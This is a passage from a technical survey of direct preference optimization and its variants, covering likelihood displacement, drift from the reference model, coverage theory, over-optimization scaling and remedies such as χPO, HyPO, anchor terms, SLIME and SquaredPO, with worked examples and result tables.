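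They also tested a remedy that follows from their account. Before DPO, they fine-tuned the model on both the chosen and rejected answers, so that the rejected ones would no longer be unlikely. The other answers then lost likelihood more slowly during DPO. Before DPO, this model won only 47% of comparisons with an ordinarily fine-tuned one, which is unsurprising because it had also been trained on the worse answers. After four passes of DPO, it won 69% with ChatGPT as the judge and 60% with Claude 3, but after six passes these figures fell to 67% and 54%. The advantage appeared only during DPO, as the squeezing account predicts.

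Some later tests isolate the mechanism but don't show how much displacement it causes. *Gradient-Gated DPO* reproduced squeezing in a plain softmax model, without a language model. The simulation applied only the downward push, so it confirms the three-way calculation but leaves out the upward push that can cancel the effect. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), a study of image-and-text models, attributes squeezing to "easy negatives", rejected answers that the model already ranks far below the chosen ones. DPO gives pairs with easy negatives less weight, but often not enough less to suppress the push on the rejected answer. These pairs may differ considerably from pairs with high CHES scores, so a filter designed to catch one kind could miss the other.

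Other pairs in the dataset can also move the probability. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) compared updates on isolated pairs with updates on many pairs together. Answers similar in meaning to the chosen one also became more likely, and updates on many pairs interfered with one another. The paper proposes this interference as a possible cause of displacement. The theory in *Unintentional Unalignment* includes a similar effect for one-token answers. If two prompts have similar hidden embeddings, training on the first also shifts probability on the second toward the first prompt's chosen token. This can make the second prompt's own chosen token less likely even if the labels do not conflict.

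*Differential Information Distribution* (2025) proposes nearly the opposite of squeezing. It suggests that learning preferences that reward many different qualities, such as helpfulness, safety and style, may spread probability more evenly. Chosen answers often lie near the peaks of the reference model's distribution, so this smoothing could lower their probability, and displacement would be a normal part of learning a complex task. This remains a hypothesis, but measuring the entropy of the output distribution (how spread out it is) could distinguish the two effects, because smoothing raises entropy and squeezing lowers it. The growing certainty that Ren and Sutherland measured supports squeezing in their long runs, but smoothing could still dominate in shorter runs or with more varied preferences.

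## Why can the model drift away from its reference distribution?

Training can move probability to outputs that resemble neither trajectory in a pair, and DPO has no term that counteracts this shift. The RLHF objective penalizes divergence from the reference model on everything the trained model generates. DPO takes $\beta$ from that objective but computes log-ratios only for the trajectories in its pairs, so $\beta$ limits drift only through those trajectories.

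### Two models with the same loss

Suppose a prompt has three possible outputs. A is the chosen trajectory, B is the rejected one, and C never appears in the data. The table compares two trained models with the reference model.

| | Reference | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of A | 0.495 | 0.98 | 0.1 |
| Probability of B | 0.495 | 0.0098 | 0.001 |
| Probability of C | 0.01 | 0.0102 | 0.899 |
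| DPO loss, $\beta = 0.1$ | 0.693 | 0.489 | 0.489 |
| KL divergence from the reference | 0 | 0.63 | 3.9 |

Both trained models make A 100 times as likely as B. The reference model gives A and B equal probability, so the log-ratio gap is log 100, or 4.6, and the implicit rewards differ by 0.46. The first model has drifted about as little as this gap allows, but the second writes C nine times out of ten.

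The less likely C is under the reference model, the larger the drift can be. With a reference probability of 0.01 for C, a model that always writes C has a KL divergence of log(1/0.01), or 4.6, from the reference model. If the reference probability were one in a million, the divergence would be 13.8. For a model that always writes the 500-token answer with a log-likelihood of −347, it would be 347.

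Each trained model is the exact RLHF optimum for some reward function. The formula for $\pi^*$ implies that the first model is optimal if C's reward is 0.07 below A's, and the second is optimal if C's reward is 0.61 above A's. The data do not include any judgment of C, so the loss provides no basis for choosing between the two models.

Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, prove that the DPO loss also follows from a weaker objective, whose penalty covers only the outputs in the data. Under that objective, C's probability can grow without penalty, and the second model is optimal if C's reward is just 0.06 above A's. They also show that if some output outside the data has a reward at least as high as that of every output in the data, the optimum gives each output in the data at most 37% of its reference probability.

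The equal losses show that DPO permits the second model, but training may never reach it. If every output had its own independent score, a step on this pair would raise A's score, lower B's by the same amount and leave C's unchanged. By the time A was 100 times as likely as B, C's probability would have fallen to 0.002. In a language model, however, an update for A and B can also change C's score, as happened when "Yes" became more likely after training on "No" over "Never".

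### Unseen outputs under DPO and PPO

Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024) make an early version of this argument in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* They prove that every model PPO can find by optimizing a reward model fitted to the pairs also minimizes the DPO loss, but that the DPO loss has other minima. Their example has three outputs, with reference probabilities of 0.5, 0.5 and 0. A model that gives them probabilities of 0.1, 0 and 0.9 minimizes the DPO loss because the rejected output, the second, has probability zero. PPO cannot produce this model because its KL penalty is infinite when a model gives any probability to an output whose reference probability is zero.

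Xu and colleagues trained small neural networks on a problem with eight prompts and eight responses, where the preference data covered only some of the pairs. DPO gave several unseen responses more probability than the reference model did, in one case raising it from 0.11 to 0.23. The reward model for PPO also gave some unseen responses too high a reward, but PPO kept their probabilities low. Xu and colleagues attribute this to the KL penalty, which PPO applies to the responses it generates during training.

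In larger experiments on dialogue and programming, PPO beat the other methods on every task. It benefited from careful engineering, including large batches and a reference model that slowly followed the trained one. A moving reference limits how fast the model drifts but not how far it can eventually drift, so these results don't show that staying close to the original model is best.

### The coverage condition

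Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, derive a condition under which DPO does match KL-regularized reinforcement learning. They call it global coverage. There must be a constant $M$ such that, for every model that training could produce,

$$\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} \le M \quad \text{for every prompt } x \text{ and output } y$$

In the three-output example, $M$ is 100, because a model could always write C. Suppose also that DPO's implicit rewards have a mean squared error of $\varepsilon$ on samples from the reference model, ignoring any offset that depends only on the prompt. Song and colleagues prove that DPO's score on the RLHF objective then falls short of the optimum by at most a constant times $M\sqrt{\varepsilon}$.

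The second model shows why coverage matters. Suppose the true rewards are 0.46 for A and 0 for both B and C. The model's implicit rewards have the right difference between A and B, but its implicit reward for C is 1.07 too high relative to the other two. The reference model writes C only 1% of the time, so the mean squared error over the reference model's samples is about 0.01. The second model writes C 90% of the time, so the error over its own outputs is about 1.03, roughly 90 times larger. $M$ is the upper limit on this ratio.

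If coverage fails, even accurate rewards do not guarantee that the model stays close to its reference distribution. Song and colleagues prove this for DPO with an example of three outputs, in which the reference model gives the third a probability of zero. Suppose $\beta$ is 0.1 and the implicit rewards of the other two outputs are each too low by only 0.01. Their probabilities are then 90.5% of the optimal values, and the remaining 9.5% goes to the third output, which makes the KL divergence infinite. The DPO proof does not require judges who always agree, unlike the example by Xu and colleagues. Song and colleagues also prove a similar result for IPO.

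A real language model gives every output some probability, so $M$ is finite. But at least one of the roughly 10⁹⁴ possible outputs of 20 tokens must have a reference probability of 10⁻⁹⁴ or less. For a model that could learn to write any output, $M$ is therefore so large that the guarantee has very little practical use.

Reinforcement learning needs only local coverage, which limits the ratio of the model's output probabilities to the reference's for models within a certain KL divergence of the reference. If the reward model's scores lie between $-R$ and $R$, the RLHF solution has a KL divergence from the reference of at most $2R/\beta$, which is 20 for $R = 1$ and $\beta = 0.1$. This result relies on bounded scores, and Song and colleagues acknowledge that RLHF would also fail if its reward model gave an unseen output an unlimited score. Developers routinely clip or normalize reward model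 scores, whereas DPO's implicit reward has no natural limit.

The theory suggests a simple test, which is to keep the DPO loss and add the missing penalty. Song and colleagues call this hybrid preference optimization (HyPO). During training the model generates new outputs without anyone labelling them, and a KL penalty applies to those outputs. They compared HyPO with DPO on Reddit summaries, training Pythia models for one pass and averaging over three random seeds:

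| Model and method | Win rate, judged by GPT-4 | KL divergence from the reference |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 billion parameters, DPO | 42.2% | 44.9 |
| 1.4 billion parameters, HyPO | 46.4% | 27.1 |
| 2.8 billion parameters, DPO | 44.4% | 69.0 |
| 2.8 billion parameters, HyPO | 50.5% | 49.0 |

The penalty reduced drift at both model sizes. The win rate also rose, but the increase is less clear for the smaller model, where the standard deviations are about 2.5 points. HyPO still did worse than PPO, which suggests that the missing penalty explains only part of DPO's disadvantage.

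### χPO, a stronger penalty for fixed data

KL divergence is itself a weak limit on how much one output can grow. Suppose a model writes one particular output 10% of the time, although the reference probability was about one in 500 million, and otherwise behaves like the reference model. Its KL divergence is only 1.7. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, argue that this makes KL regularization too weak for training on a fixed dataset. Their method, χPO, changes one function in the DPO loss:

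$$\mathcal{L}_{\chi\text{PO}} = -\log\sigma\left(\beta\,\phi(\rho_c) - \beta\,\phi(\rho_r)\right), \qquad \phi(\rho) = \rho + \log\rho$$

Here $\rho$ is the trained model's probability for a trajectory divided by the reference model's. DPO uses only $\log \rho$. The added $\rho$ comes from a penalty on the χ² divergence, which averages $\rho$ over the trained model's outputs, whereas KL divergence averages $\log \rho$. This penalty rises steeply when the trained model often produces an output that is very unlikely under the reference model. The full algorithm also clips the difference inside $\sigma$ to a fixed range.

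The new loss distinguishes the two models in the example. At $\beta = 0.1$, the loss is 0.418 for the first model and 0.481 for the second, because A's ratio is 1.98 in the first and 0.20 in the second.

The extra term also lets training reach a given reward difference with much less movement. Suppose the chosen trajectory's implicit reward must lead by 1 and the rejected trajectory's probability stays the same. With $\beta = 0.1$, DPO has to make the chosen trajectory about 22,000 times as likely, while χPO has to make it only 8.8 times as likely. But the extra term does little once the chosen trajectory has become unlikely. At a log-ratio of −5, the ratio is only 0.007, so the loss behaves almost exactly like DPO's.

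Huang and colleagues prove a guarantee that depends on how well the data cover the model one hopes to match, not every model training could produce. They measure coverage by the average ratio $\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}}$ over that model's outputs. The average is 2.02 for a model that always writes A and 100 for one that always writes C. The number of pairs needed grows in proportion to this average, so matching the second model takes about 50 times as many pairs as matching the first. The proof assumes that the network can represent the optimal model and that implicit rewards stay within a known range.

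One example shows what happens when the data leave out important outputs. With a dataset of 100 pairs, the example has a common output with a reference probability of 0.5 and a reward of 0.5, and two rare outputs with reference probabilities of 0.005 each, one with a reward of 1 and the other with a reward of 0. All other outputs have a reward of 0. There is about a 13% chance that neither rare output appears in any pair, in which case the data provide no information about which one is good.

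Suppose it is wrong and $\beta$ is 0.1. DPO's optimum gives the bad rare output a probability of 60% and has an average reward of 0.20, less than the reference model's 0.26. χPO gives that output only 3% and has an average reward of 0.47. DPO also lowers the probability of the common output, which does appear in the data, from 50% to 40%, so the same mistake also causes likelihood displacement. Raising $\beta$ to 0.2 increases DPO's average reward to 0.42, but Huang and colleagues prove that no choice of $\beta$ closes the gap in general as the dataset grows.

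They also trained Pythia-1B on the Reddit summaries, with GPT-4o as the judge and three random seeds per setting:

| $\beta$ | Passes through the data | χPO win rate | DPO win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1% | 50.3% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8% | 3.4% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

χPO and DPO perform nearly equally at their best settings, so χPO's advantage here is that it tolerates long training and a badly chosen $\beta$. Part of this advantage comes from comparing the methods at the same $\beta$, where χPO regularizes more strongly than DPO. χPO also did not prevent over-optimization completely, since four passes at $\beta = 0.05$ lowered its score by 8.5 points.

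### Movement to unseen outputs can help

When probability moves to outputs outside the data, those outputs are sometimes good. Song and colleagues give an example with three outputs described by two features, in which the data contain only the first two outputs. Suppose the rewards are 1, 5.5 and 10 (the printed example reverses this order, which would make an output in the data the best one). Because the reward depends linearly on the features, comparisons of the first two outputs are enough to predict that the third is better. Both DPO and RLHF can then make the two outputs in the data less likely and the unseen one more likely, as a developer would want.

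They reproduced this with 100 responses, each described by 16 features. They trained on 10,000 comparisons among 50 of the responses, which did not include the best one. Under both DPO and reinforcement learning, the average log-probability of the preferred responses fell while the best response became more likely.

A second simulation had 500 responses with no shared features, so comparisons of some responses gave no information about the others. DPO raised the average probability of the unseen responses, whose rewards were random. This is somewhat puzzling, because plain gradient descent on one independent score per response leaves the unseen scores unchanged and, from a uniform start, can only lower the unseen responses' probabilities. Something else in the setup, such as the optimizer, probably caused the rise. The first simulation is therefore more useful, and it shows that drift to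 unseen outputs can be an improvement if the model generalizes correctly.

### Quality rises and then falls

Harmful drift is usually called over-optimization. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured it for training with a separate reward model in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human judges and trained a second reward model on its labels. They optimized against the second model and tracked the gold score, which can fall if optimization goes too far.

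DPO has no separate reward model, but the quality of its outputs follows a similar curve. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on the Reddit summaries, using DPO, IPO and SLiC with seven values of $\beta$ each. GPT-4 then compared the models' summaries with those in the dataset. For all three losses, the win rate first rose and then fell as KL divergence from the reference model increased.

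The decline often began early. With a small $\beta$, which allows more drift, the 6.9-billion-parameter models mostly did best after training on only a quarter of the data. The smallest model drifted furthest and began to decline almost immediately. IPO was less prone to the problem and usually had a lower KL divergence, as expected from its finite target for the gap.

Rafailov and colleagues fitted the win rates with a formula that Gao and colleagues had developed for reinforcement learning:

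$$R(d) = d\,(a - b\log d), \qquad d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})}$$

The constants $a$ and $b$ depend on the model and the data. The derivative is $a - b - b\log d$, so quality peaks at $d = e^{a/b - 1}$. If $a/b$ were 3, the peak would come at a KL divergence of about 55. The formula had half the error of a quadratic in KL divergence, but a quadratic in $d$ fitted about as well as the formula, so the data support the rise and fall more strongly than this equation.

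Within each model size, the usual training statistics, loss and implicit reward accuracy, had no clear relation to the win rate. A fall in the chosen trajectory's likelihood was not a reliable sign of declining quality either. When Rafailov and colleagues plotted win rate against the average implicit reward of chosen summaries, the win rate first rose as that reward fell and declined only after the reward had fallen further.

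A length penalty changed the trade-off between win rate and drift, but the models still over-optimized. Similar curves appeared for Gemma 2 2B and on the HH-RLHF dialogues, so the pattern is not limited to one model family or to summarization, although all these models are small by current standards.

### Online and offline training

An obvious response is to collect new data as the model changes. *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (2024), a study from Google DeepMind, found a clear advantage for online training, in which the model generates new outputs as it learns. Neither the coverage nor the quality of the offline data convincingly explained the gap by itself. Compared with online training, offline training produced models that were better at telling which of two outputs was preferred but worse at writing good ones.

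The second finding fits the three-output example, in which the second model is as good as the first at ranking A above B but mostly writes C. The first finding seems to conflict with the coverage theory, though the conflict may be smaller than it looks, because DPO still has no penalty on the model's own outputs when a fixed dataset has better coverage. The experiments and the theorems also define coverage for different purposes, so the experiments do not refute the theorems. They do suggest that coverage is not the whole explanation for the drift.

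In *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*, Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024) separated the effects of on-policy sampling from those of a "negative gradient", which makes some outputs less likely. Earlier comparisons had often mixed the two. DPO has only the negative gradient. PPO has both, since it also lowers the probability of samples whose reward is below average. Supervised training on preferred outputs has neither.

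They compared these methods on small artificial problems, synthetic language tasks and two preference datasets, AlpacaFarm and UltraFeedback. Methods with either ingredient generally beat methods with neither, and the two had complementary benefits. Both mattered most when the best outputs were unlikely under the reference model. When those outputs were already likely, offline supervised training could be enough.

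Tajwar and colleagues also describe a drawback of the negative gradient in offline training. Lowering the probability of bad outputs moves the model further from the reference than training that only raises likelihoods. The probability removed from a rejected output can go to outputs outside the data, where no offline pair will correct a mistake. In online training, the model may later sample such an output, which would then receive a score.

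These comparisons date from 2024, and later practice does not always follow them. Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3, for example, used pairs built from two other models. The 2026 proof by Pipano and colleagues supports the older diagnosis of the DPO loss, but it does not measure how much online data helps current models.

### What fresh pairs can correct

Fresh pairs bring unsampled outputs into the loss. In the three-output example, only about 2% of pairs contain C together with A or B when the reference model generates both outputs, compared with 18% when the second model does. Suppose the judge prefers A in a pair of A and C. C's implicit reward exceeds A's by 0.61, so the DPO loss gives the pair a weight of 0.65 and pushes A up and C down. $\beta$ then affects C as well.

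This correction comes late because C appears often in the training pairs only once the model produces it often. It can also be slow because 81% of the second model's pairs contain C twice and so provide no training signal. Sampling more outputs per prompt, or generating some from an earlier version of the model, would give more useful comparisons. Tajwar and colleagues observe a trade-off between drawing new samples and taking more training steps on existing ones.

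New samples cannot correct errors in the reward model. If it wrongly prefers C to A, every new pair containing both reinforces the error. Gao and colleagues found over-optimization in reinforcement learning, where the model generates new outputs throughout training, so on-policy sampling alone does not prevent it. In the study by Tajwar and colleagues, the on-policy methods used a reward model trained on the same preference data as the offline methods. Their advantage therefore came from applying that information to new outputs, and any mistakes in the reward model remained.

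Fresh pairs don't solve the loss's other problems. Two samples from the same model can share many tokens, so their gradients can still be entangled. If the same output wins every comparison, DPO still has no finite target for the gap.

### Losses without a reference model

SimPO and similar methods use no reference model during training, so their losses don't measure how far a trajectory's probability has moved. Leaving out the reference model doesn't change the gap between A and B, because the reference model gives both the same probability. The two trained models again have equal losses, even though one mostly writes C.

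For other pairs, removing the reference model can increase or reduce drift, because it changes how far the likelihoods have to move. Ignoring length normalization, if the reference model makes the chosen trajectory 100 times less likely than the rejected one and $\beta = 0.1$, DPO reaches a reward lead of 0.46 when the two trajectories become equally likely. A loss on the raw log-likelihoods reaches the same lead only when the chosen trajectory is 100 times as likely as the rejected one, which takes twice as large a change in the log-likelihood gap. If the reference model already favours the chosen trajectory by a factor of 100, the raw loss starts with that lead, while DPO starts from zero and has to widen the gap further to reach it.

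Without length normalization, a loss on raw log-likelihoods is the same as DPO with a reference model that gives every output equal probability. The corresponding RLHF objective rewards a spread-out distribution instead of closeness to the starting model. Drift from the starting model then depends on the learning rate, the number of steps and the data.

The learning rate strongly affects drift because, for small changes, KL divergence grows with the square of the change in the parameters. Doubling an early step therefore roughly quadruples its KL divergence. This is consistent with the SimPO runs on Llama 3, where a lower learning rate avoided most of the loss in mathematical performance. Varied data also help limit drift, because more outputs then resemble at least one training pair.

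Developers can still measure drift in these methods if they keep a copy of the starting model, by generating new outputs with the trained model and averaging their log-ratios. For the second model, about nine of every ten samples would be C, each with a log-ratio of 4.5, so even a small sample would reveal the change. The only trajectories in the training data, A and B, have log-ratios of −1.6 and −6.2. From these, developers could tell that probability has left the pair but not which output has gained it.

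## Which changes to the loss or the data help, and what do they cost?

A loss that depends only on the likelihood gap cannot control how likely the two trajectories end up, or which other outputs gain any probability those trajectories lose. Developers can add a term for absolute likelihood, replace the reward inside the loss, separately adjust how strongly the loss pushes on each trajectory, or treat troublesome pairs differently. Most of these changes add settings to tune, and several improve one kind of test score while lowering another.

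### Anchor terms

The simplest remedy adds the SFT loss on the chosen trajectory to the contrastive loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{contrast}} - \alpha \log \pi_\theta(y_c \mid x)$$

Contrastive preference optimization (CPO), developed for machine translation in 2024, uses this form with no reference model in the contrastive part. Li, Xia and colleagues (2025) summarize the justification in *Length-Controlled Margin-Based Preference Optimization without Reference Model*. If the reference model matched the distribution of chosen outputs perfectly, the DPO loss would exceed the loss with a uniform reference, which gives every output the same probability, by at most a constant. Training can then omit the reference model, which saves memory, and the anchor restrains the model instead.

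Iterative reasoning preference optimization, also from 2024, applies an anchor to mathematics. The model samples several chains of reasoning per question, a checker pairs correct chains with incorrect ones, and training uses DPO plus the chosen chain's average log-likelihood per token. The cycle repeats with the new model. After one round, Llama 2 70B Chat improved from 55.6% to 73.1% on the GSM8K school mathematics problems with the anchor, and to 61.8% without it. Without the anchor, the likelihood of the correct chains fell during training. Four rounds with the anchor raised accuracy to 81.6%.

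Dividing by length makes this anchor's effective weight smaller than its coefficient $\alpha$. For a chain of 200 tokens, an $\alpha$ of 1 adds 0.005 to the push on the chosen log-likelihood, while DPO's own push starts at 0.05 when $\beta = 0.1$. The total push on the chosen output therefore starts at only 1.1 times the push on the rejected one. The ratio rises to 1.5 when DPO's weight $\sigma(-z)$ has fallen to 0.1.

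DPO-Positive, which Pal and colleagues proposed in 2024, switches the anchor on only when it is needed:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log\sigma\left(z - \beta\lambda \max\left(0,\; \log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c \mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y_c \mid x)}\right)\right)$$

The penalty is zero as long as the chosen trajectory is at least as likely as under the reference model. Below that level, the loss gradient with respect to the chosen log-likelihood is $1+\lambda$ times as large in magnitude as the gradient with respect to the rejected one. The method therefore keeps chosen trajectories near their starting likelihood, but the penalty does not help raise them above it.

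As the disentanglement band implies, too strong an anchor raises the rejected trajectory as well. Take the pair with squared gradient norms of 4 (chosen) and 9 (rejected) and an inner product of 5, at the start of DPO training with $\beta = 0.1$. With an anchor of weight $\alpha$, the chosen log-likelihood changes in proportion to $4(0.05+\alpha) - 5(0.05)$ and the rejected one in proportion to $5(0.05+\alpha) - 9(0.05)$:

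| Anchor weight $\alpha$ | Chosen | Rejected | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.05 | −0.20 | +0.15 |
| 0.02 | +0.03 | −0.10 | +0.13 |
| 0.05 | +0.15 | +0.05 | +0.10 |
| 0.2 | +0.75 | +0.80 | −0.05 |
| 1 | +3.95 | +4.80 | −0.85 |

An anchor weight of 0.05 already makes both trajectories more likely, and at 0.2 the rejected one gains more than the chosen one. If the rejected trajectory is a harmful answer, an anchor this strong fixes one failure but makes the harmful answer more likely.

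Im, Danieli and colleagues (2026), in *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization*, tested DPO with an anchor and DPO-Positive as baselines for their own method. They trained three models on UltraFeedback and measured the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 and the average change on seven tests of knowledge and common sense:

| | Mistral 7B Instruct | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | OLMo 7B SFT |
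|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate before training | 18.2% | 18.8% | 4.5% |
| DPO | 23.7% | 21.7% | 9.0% |
| DPO with anchor | 20.1% | 4.1% | 2.7% |
| DPO-Positive | 18.2% | 15.9% | 4.4% |
| Change on seven tests, DPO | −2.8 | −3.3 | −1.6 |
| DPO with anchor | +3.9 | +0.5 | −4.9 |
| DPO-Positive | +0.8 | +1.4 | +1.3 |

All three models gave worse answers when trained with either anchored method than with plain DPO, but the anchored methods usually preserved knowledge better. DPO-Positive barely changed the win rates of Mistral and OLMo, as expected from a method that keeps chosen answers near their starting likelihood.

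The data probably contributed to Llama 3.1's collapse to 4.1%. A mixture of models wrote the answers in UltraFeedback in 2023, and many of the chosen ones may be worse than Llama 3.1's own. An anchor trains the model to imitate them anyway. Imitation was much safer in the mathematics experiment because the model had written the chosen chains itself and a checker had confirmed their final answers.

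### Floors, moving margins and a third answer

Afanasyev and Iov (2026), in *SLIME*, protect the rejected trajectory as well as the chosen one. Their loss has no reference model and adds three parts:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\lambda_w\, \bar{s}_c \;+\; \lambda_l\, \mathbb{E}_{t \in y_r}\!\left[\mathrm{softplus}(-\log \pi_\theta(t) - \delta)^{p}\right] \;+\; \lambda_d \max(0,\, m_h - \Delta)\;\sigma(-\kappa(\Delta - m_s))$$

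Here $\bar{s}_c$ is the chosen trajectory's average log-likelihood per token, and $\Delta$ is the difference between that average and the rejected trajectory's. The first part is an anchor. The second penalizes very low probabilities for tokens in the rejected trajectory (softplus is a smooth version of $\max(0, x)$), because a rejected answer often contains correct grammar and partly correct reasoning. The third is a hinge loss with a hard margin $m_h$, multiplied by a logistic factor that weakens its effect once $\Delta$ passes a soft margin $m_s$.

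With the published settings, $\delta = 1.25$ and $p = 2.5$, a rejected token with probability 0.9 has a penalty of 0.04 before weighting, and one with probability 0.01 has a penalty of about 21. The floor hardly affects likely tokens but heavily penalizes pushing any token's probability toward zero. The contrast stops when $\Delta$ reaches 1.5, where a typical token in the chosen trajectory is about 4.5 times as probable as one in the rejected trajectory. After that, only the anchor and the floor act on the pair, and both raise likelihoods.

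Afanasyev and Iov trained three models with 3 to 4 billion parameters on UltraFeedback:

| Score on MT-Bench / Arena-Hard | Llama 3.2 3B | Qwen3 4B | Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 4.56 / 7.5 | 5.40 / 32.1 | 4.71 / 7.6 |
| DPO | 4.92 / 11.1 | 5.30 / 39.0 | 5.15 / 11.8 |
| SimPO | 4.22 / 7.6 | 5.72 / 25.8 | 5.03 / 0.7 |
| SLIME | 5.49 / 9.7 | 5.93 / 39.8 | 6.15 / 13.1 |

SLIME had the best MT-Bench score among the trained versions of each model. On Arena-Hard, DPO beat SLIME on Llama, and SLIME's leads on the other two models were within the error ranges. Removing the anchor lowered Gemma's MT-Bench score from 6.15 to 5.21, the largest drop of any ablation, while removing the floor lowered it to 5.74.

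These results suggest that the anchor contributes most, but they don't show why. Afanasyev and Iov attribute SimPO's collapse on Gemma to "unlearning" of good answers, but they don't report any likelihoods. Each method also used the same hyperparameters for all models, and SimPO's may have suited Gemma poorly. SLIME has seven hyperparameters besides the contrast weight, so a fair comparison would take a lot of compute.

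The method of Li and colleagues, LMPO, puts its restraint into the target margin. It starts from SimPO's length-normalized rewards but replaces the constant $\gamma$ with a margin that depends on the current probabilities:

$$m = (1 - p_c)\left(1 - (p_c - p_r)^5\right)$$

Here $p_c$ and $p_r$ are length-adjusted average token probabilities. The loss standardizes $m$ using its running mean and standard deviation, then multiplies the result by $\lambda$. Training can reduce this margin by making the chosen trajectory more likely, so the margin works much like an anchor inside the logistic function.

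The fifth-power term barely affects the margin in ordinary cases. If $p_c$ is 0.4 and $p_r$ is 0.3, their difference to the fifth power is 0.00001, so the margin is almost exactly $1 - p_c$. Accordingly, replacing the fifth power with a cube changed a Llama 3 Base model's Arena-Hard score only from 30.1% to 29.3%, well within the error range. The formula also sets no lower limit on the rejected trajectory's likelihood, although rejected log-likelihoods fell less under LMPO than under SimPO in the run that Li and colleagues plotted.

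LMPO's main benefit is shorter answers of similar quality. On Mistral 7B Instruct, its answers on AlpacaEval 2 were 20% shorter than SimPO's, and its length-controlled win rate was 29.8%, against 29.7% for SimPO. LMPO also beat SimPO on Mistral 7B Base, 20.9% to 17.7%, but this result is less convincing because Meng and colleagues had published a SimPO score of 21.5% for that setting. Li and colleagues acknowledge weak results on mathematics, particularly GSM8K.

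DPO with penalization brings in a third answer. Sun (2026), in *Boosting Direct Preference Optimization with Penalization*, has the reference model write its most probable answer $y_g$ to each prompt, choosing the likeliest token at every step. The loss adds a penalty on that answer to ordinary DPO:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} + \lambda\, \max(0,\, s_r - s_c)\left[-\frac{2}{\beta_p}\log\sigma\left(-\beta_p\,\bar{s}_g - \gamma_p\right)\right]$$

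The factor $s_r - s_c$ is the log-likelihood of the rejected answer minus that of the chosen one, and $\bar{s}_g$ is the average log-likelihood per token of $y_g$. The penalty applies only while the model assigns a higher likelihood to the rejected answer than to the chosen one. Sun abbreviates the method to DPOP, which is also the usual abbreviation of DPO-Positive, but the two methods have little in common.

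This penalty leaves the push against the rejected trajectory unchanged. It might counteract the squeezing effect by holding down the probability of a likely answer, but Sun does not measure which outputs gain probability, and a reference model's most likely answer is often good.

The factor in front also depends on length. If both answers have an average log-likelihood of −0.8 per token, but the chosen one has 300 tokens and the rejected one has 200, the factor is 240 − 160 = 80. The penalty is then strong only because the chosen answer is longer.

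With the new method, Llama 3 8B Instruct reached a length-controlled win rate of 46.4% on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 41.8% for DPO and 44.0% for SimPO. Gemma 2 9B reached 78.2%, compared with 66.9% for DPO and 73.1% for SimPO. Sun ranked the settings by the same benchmark score, which favours the new method. Even so, one of the five best Llama settings scored slightly below SimPO. The type of penalty also matters, since a token-by-token unlikelihood penalty on $y_g$ did worse than no penalty.

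### Changed rewards and divergences

Another group of methods keeps a single contrastive term but changes how likelihood becomes reward. AlphaPO (2025) generalizes SimPO's reward. With $\bar{p}$ for the geometric mean of a trajectory's token probabilities, the reward is

$$r = \beta\,\frac{1 - \bar{p}^{-\alpha}}{\alpha}$$

As $\alpha$ approaches 0, this reward becomes SimPO's $\beta\log\bar{p}$. Its derivative with respect to $\log\bar{p}$ is $\beta\,\bar{p}^{-\alpha}$, so a positive $\alpha$ gives less likely trajectories more weight in the gradient. If $\bar{p}$ is 0.5 for the chosen trajectory and 0.25 for the rejected one, the chosen trajectory's weight is 0.84 times the rejected one's with $\alpha = 0.25$ and 1.19 times with $\alpha = -0.25$.

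By this ratio alone, a positive $\alpha$ makes displacement more likely. But it also makes the reward difference grow faster, from 0.69$\beta$ to 0.90$\beta$ in this example, so the pair's weight shrinks sooner and training shifts the pair's probabilities less. The net effect depends on the pair and how long training runs. The reported relative gains over SimPO are about 7% to 10% on Mistral 7B Instruct and Llama 3 8B Instruct, but the method adds one more setting.

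Pipano and colleagues change the divergence from which the reward comes. A general penalty averages some function $f(\rho)$ over the reference model's outputs, where $\rho$ is the same probability ratio as in χPO. KL divergence uses $f(\rho) = \rho\log\rho$. They derive two conditions on $f$:

- The slope of $f$ must go to minus infinity as $\rho$ approaches 0. The optimum then gives every output some probability, and a DPO-style loss follows.
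- The lowest point of $f$ must be at $\rho = 1$ or above.

The second condition concerns displacement. The function $\rho\log\rho$ fails it because the function is lowest at $\rho = 1/e$, or about 0.37, which gives the 37% limit on outputs in the data. The penalty behind χPO also fails, but by less, because it is lowest at 0.57.

Earlier work had considered only convex functions, whose graphs never bend downward. Pipano and colleagues show that convexity is unnecessary and choose $f(\rho) = (\log\rho)^2/2$, which is lowest at exactly 1. The resulting loss, SquaredPO, is DPO with the implicit reward divided by $\rho$:

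$$r = \beta\,\frac{\log\rho}{\rho}$$

As a trajectory becomes less likely, its reward falls much faster under SquaredPO than under DPO. Suppose $\beta$ is 0.01 and the chosen trajectory stays at its reference probability. SquaredPO reaches a reward lead of 1 when the rejected trajectory is about 30 times less likely than under the reference model, while DPO reaches it only when that trajectory is $e^{100}$ times less likely. The loss on a pair therefore flattens out after a much smaller change in probability under SquaredPO.

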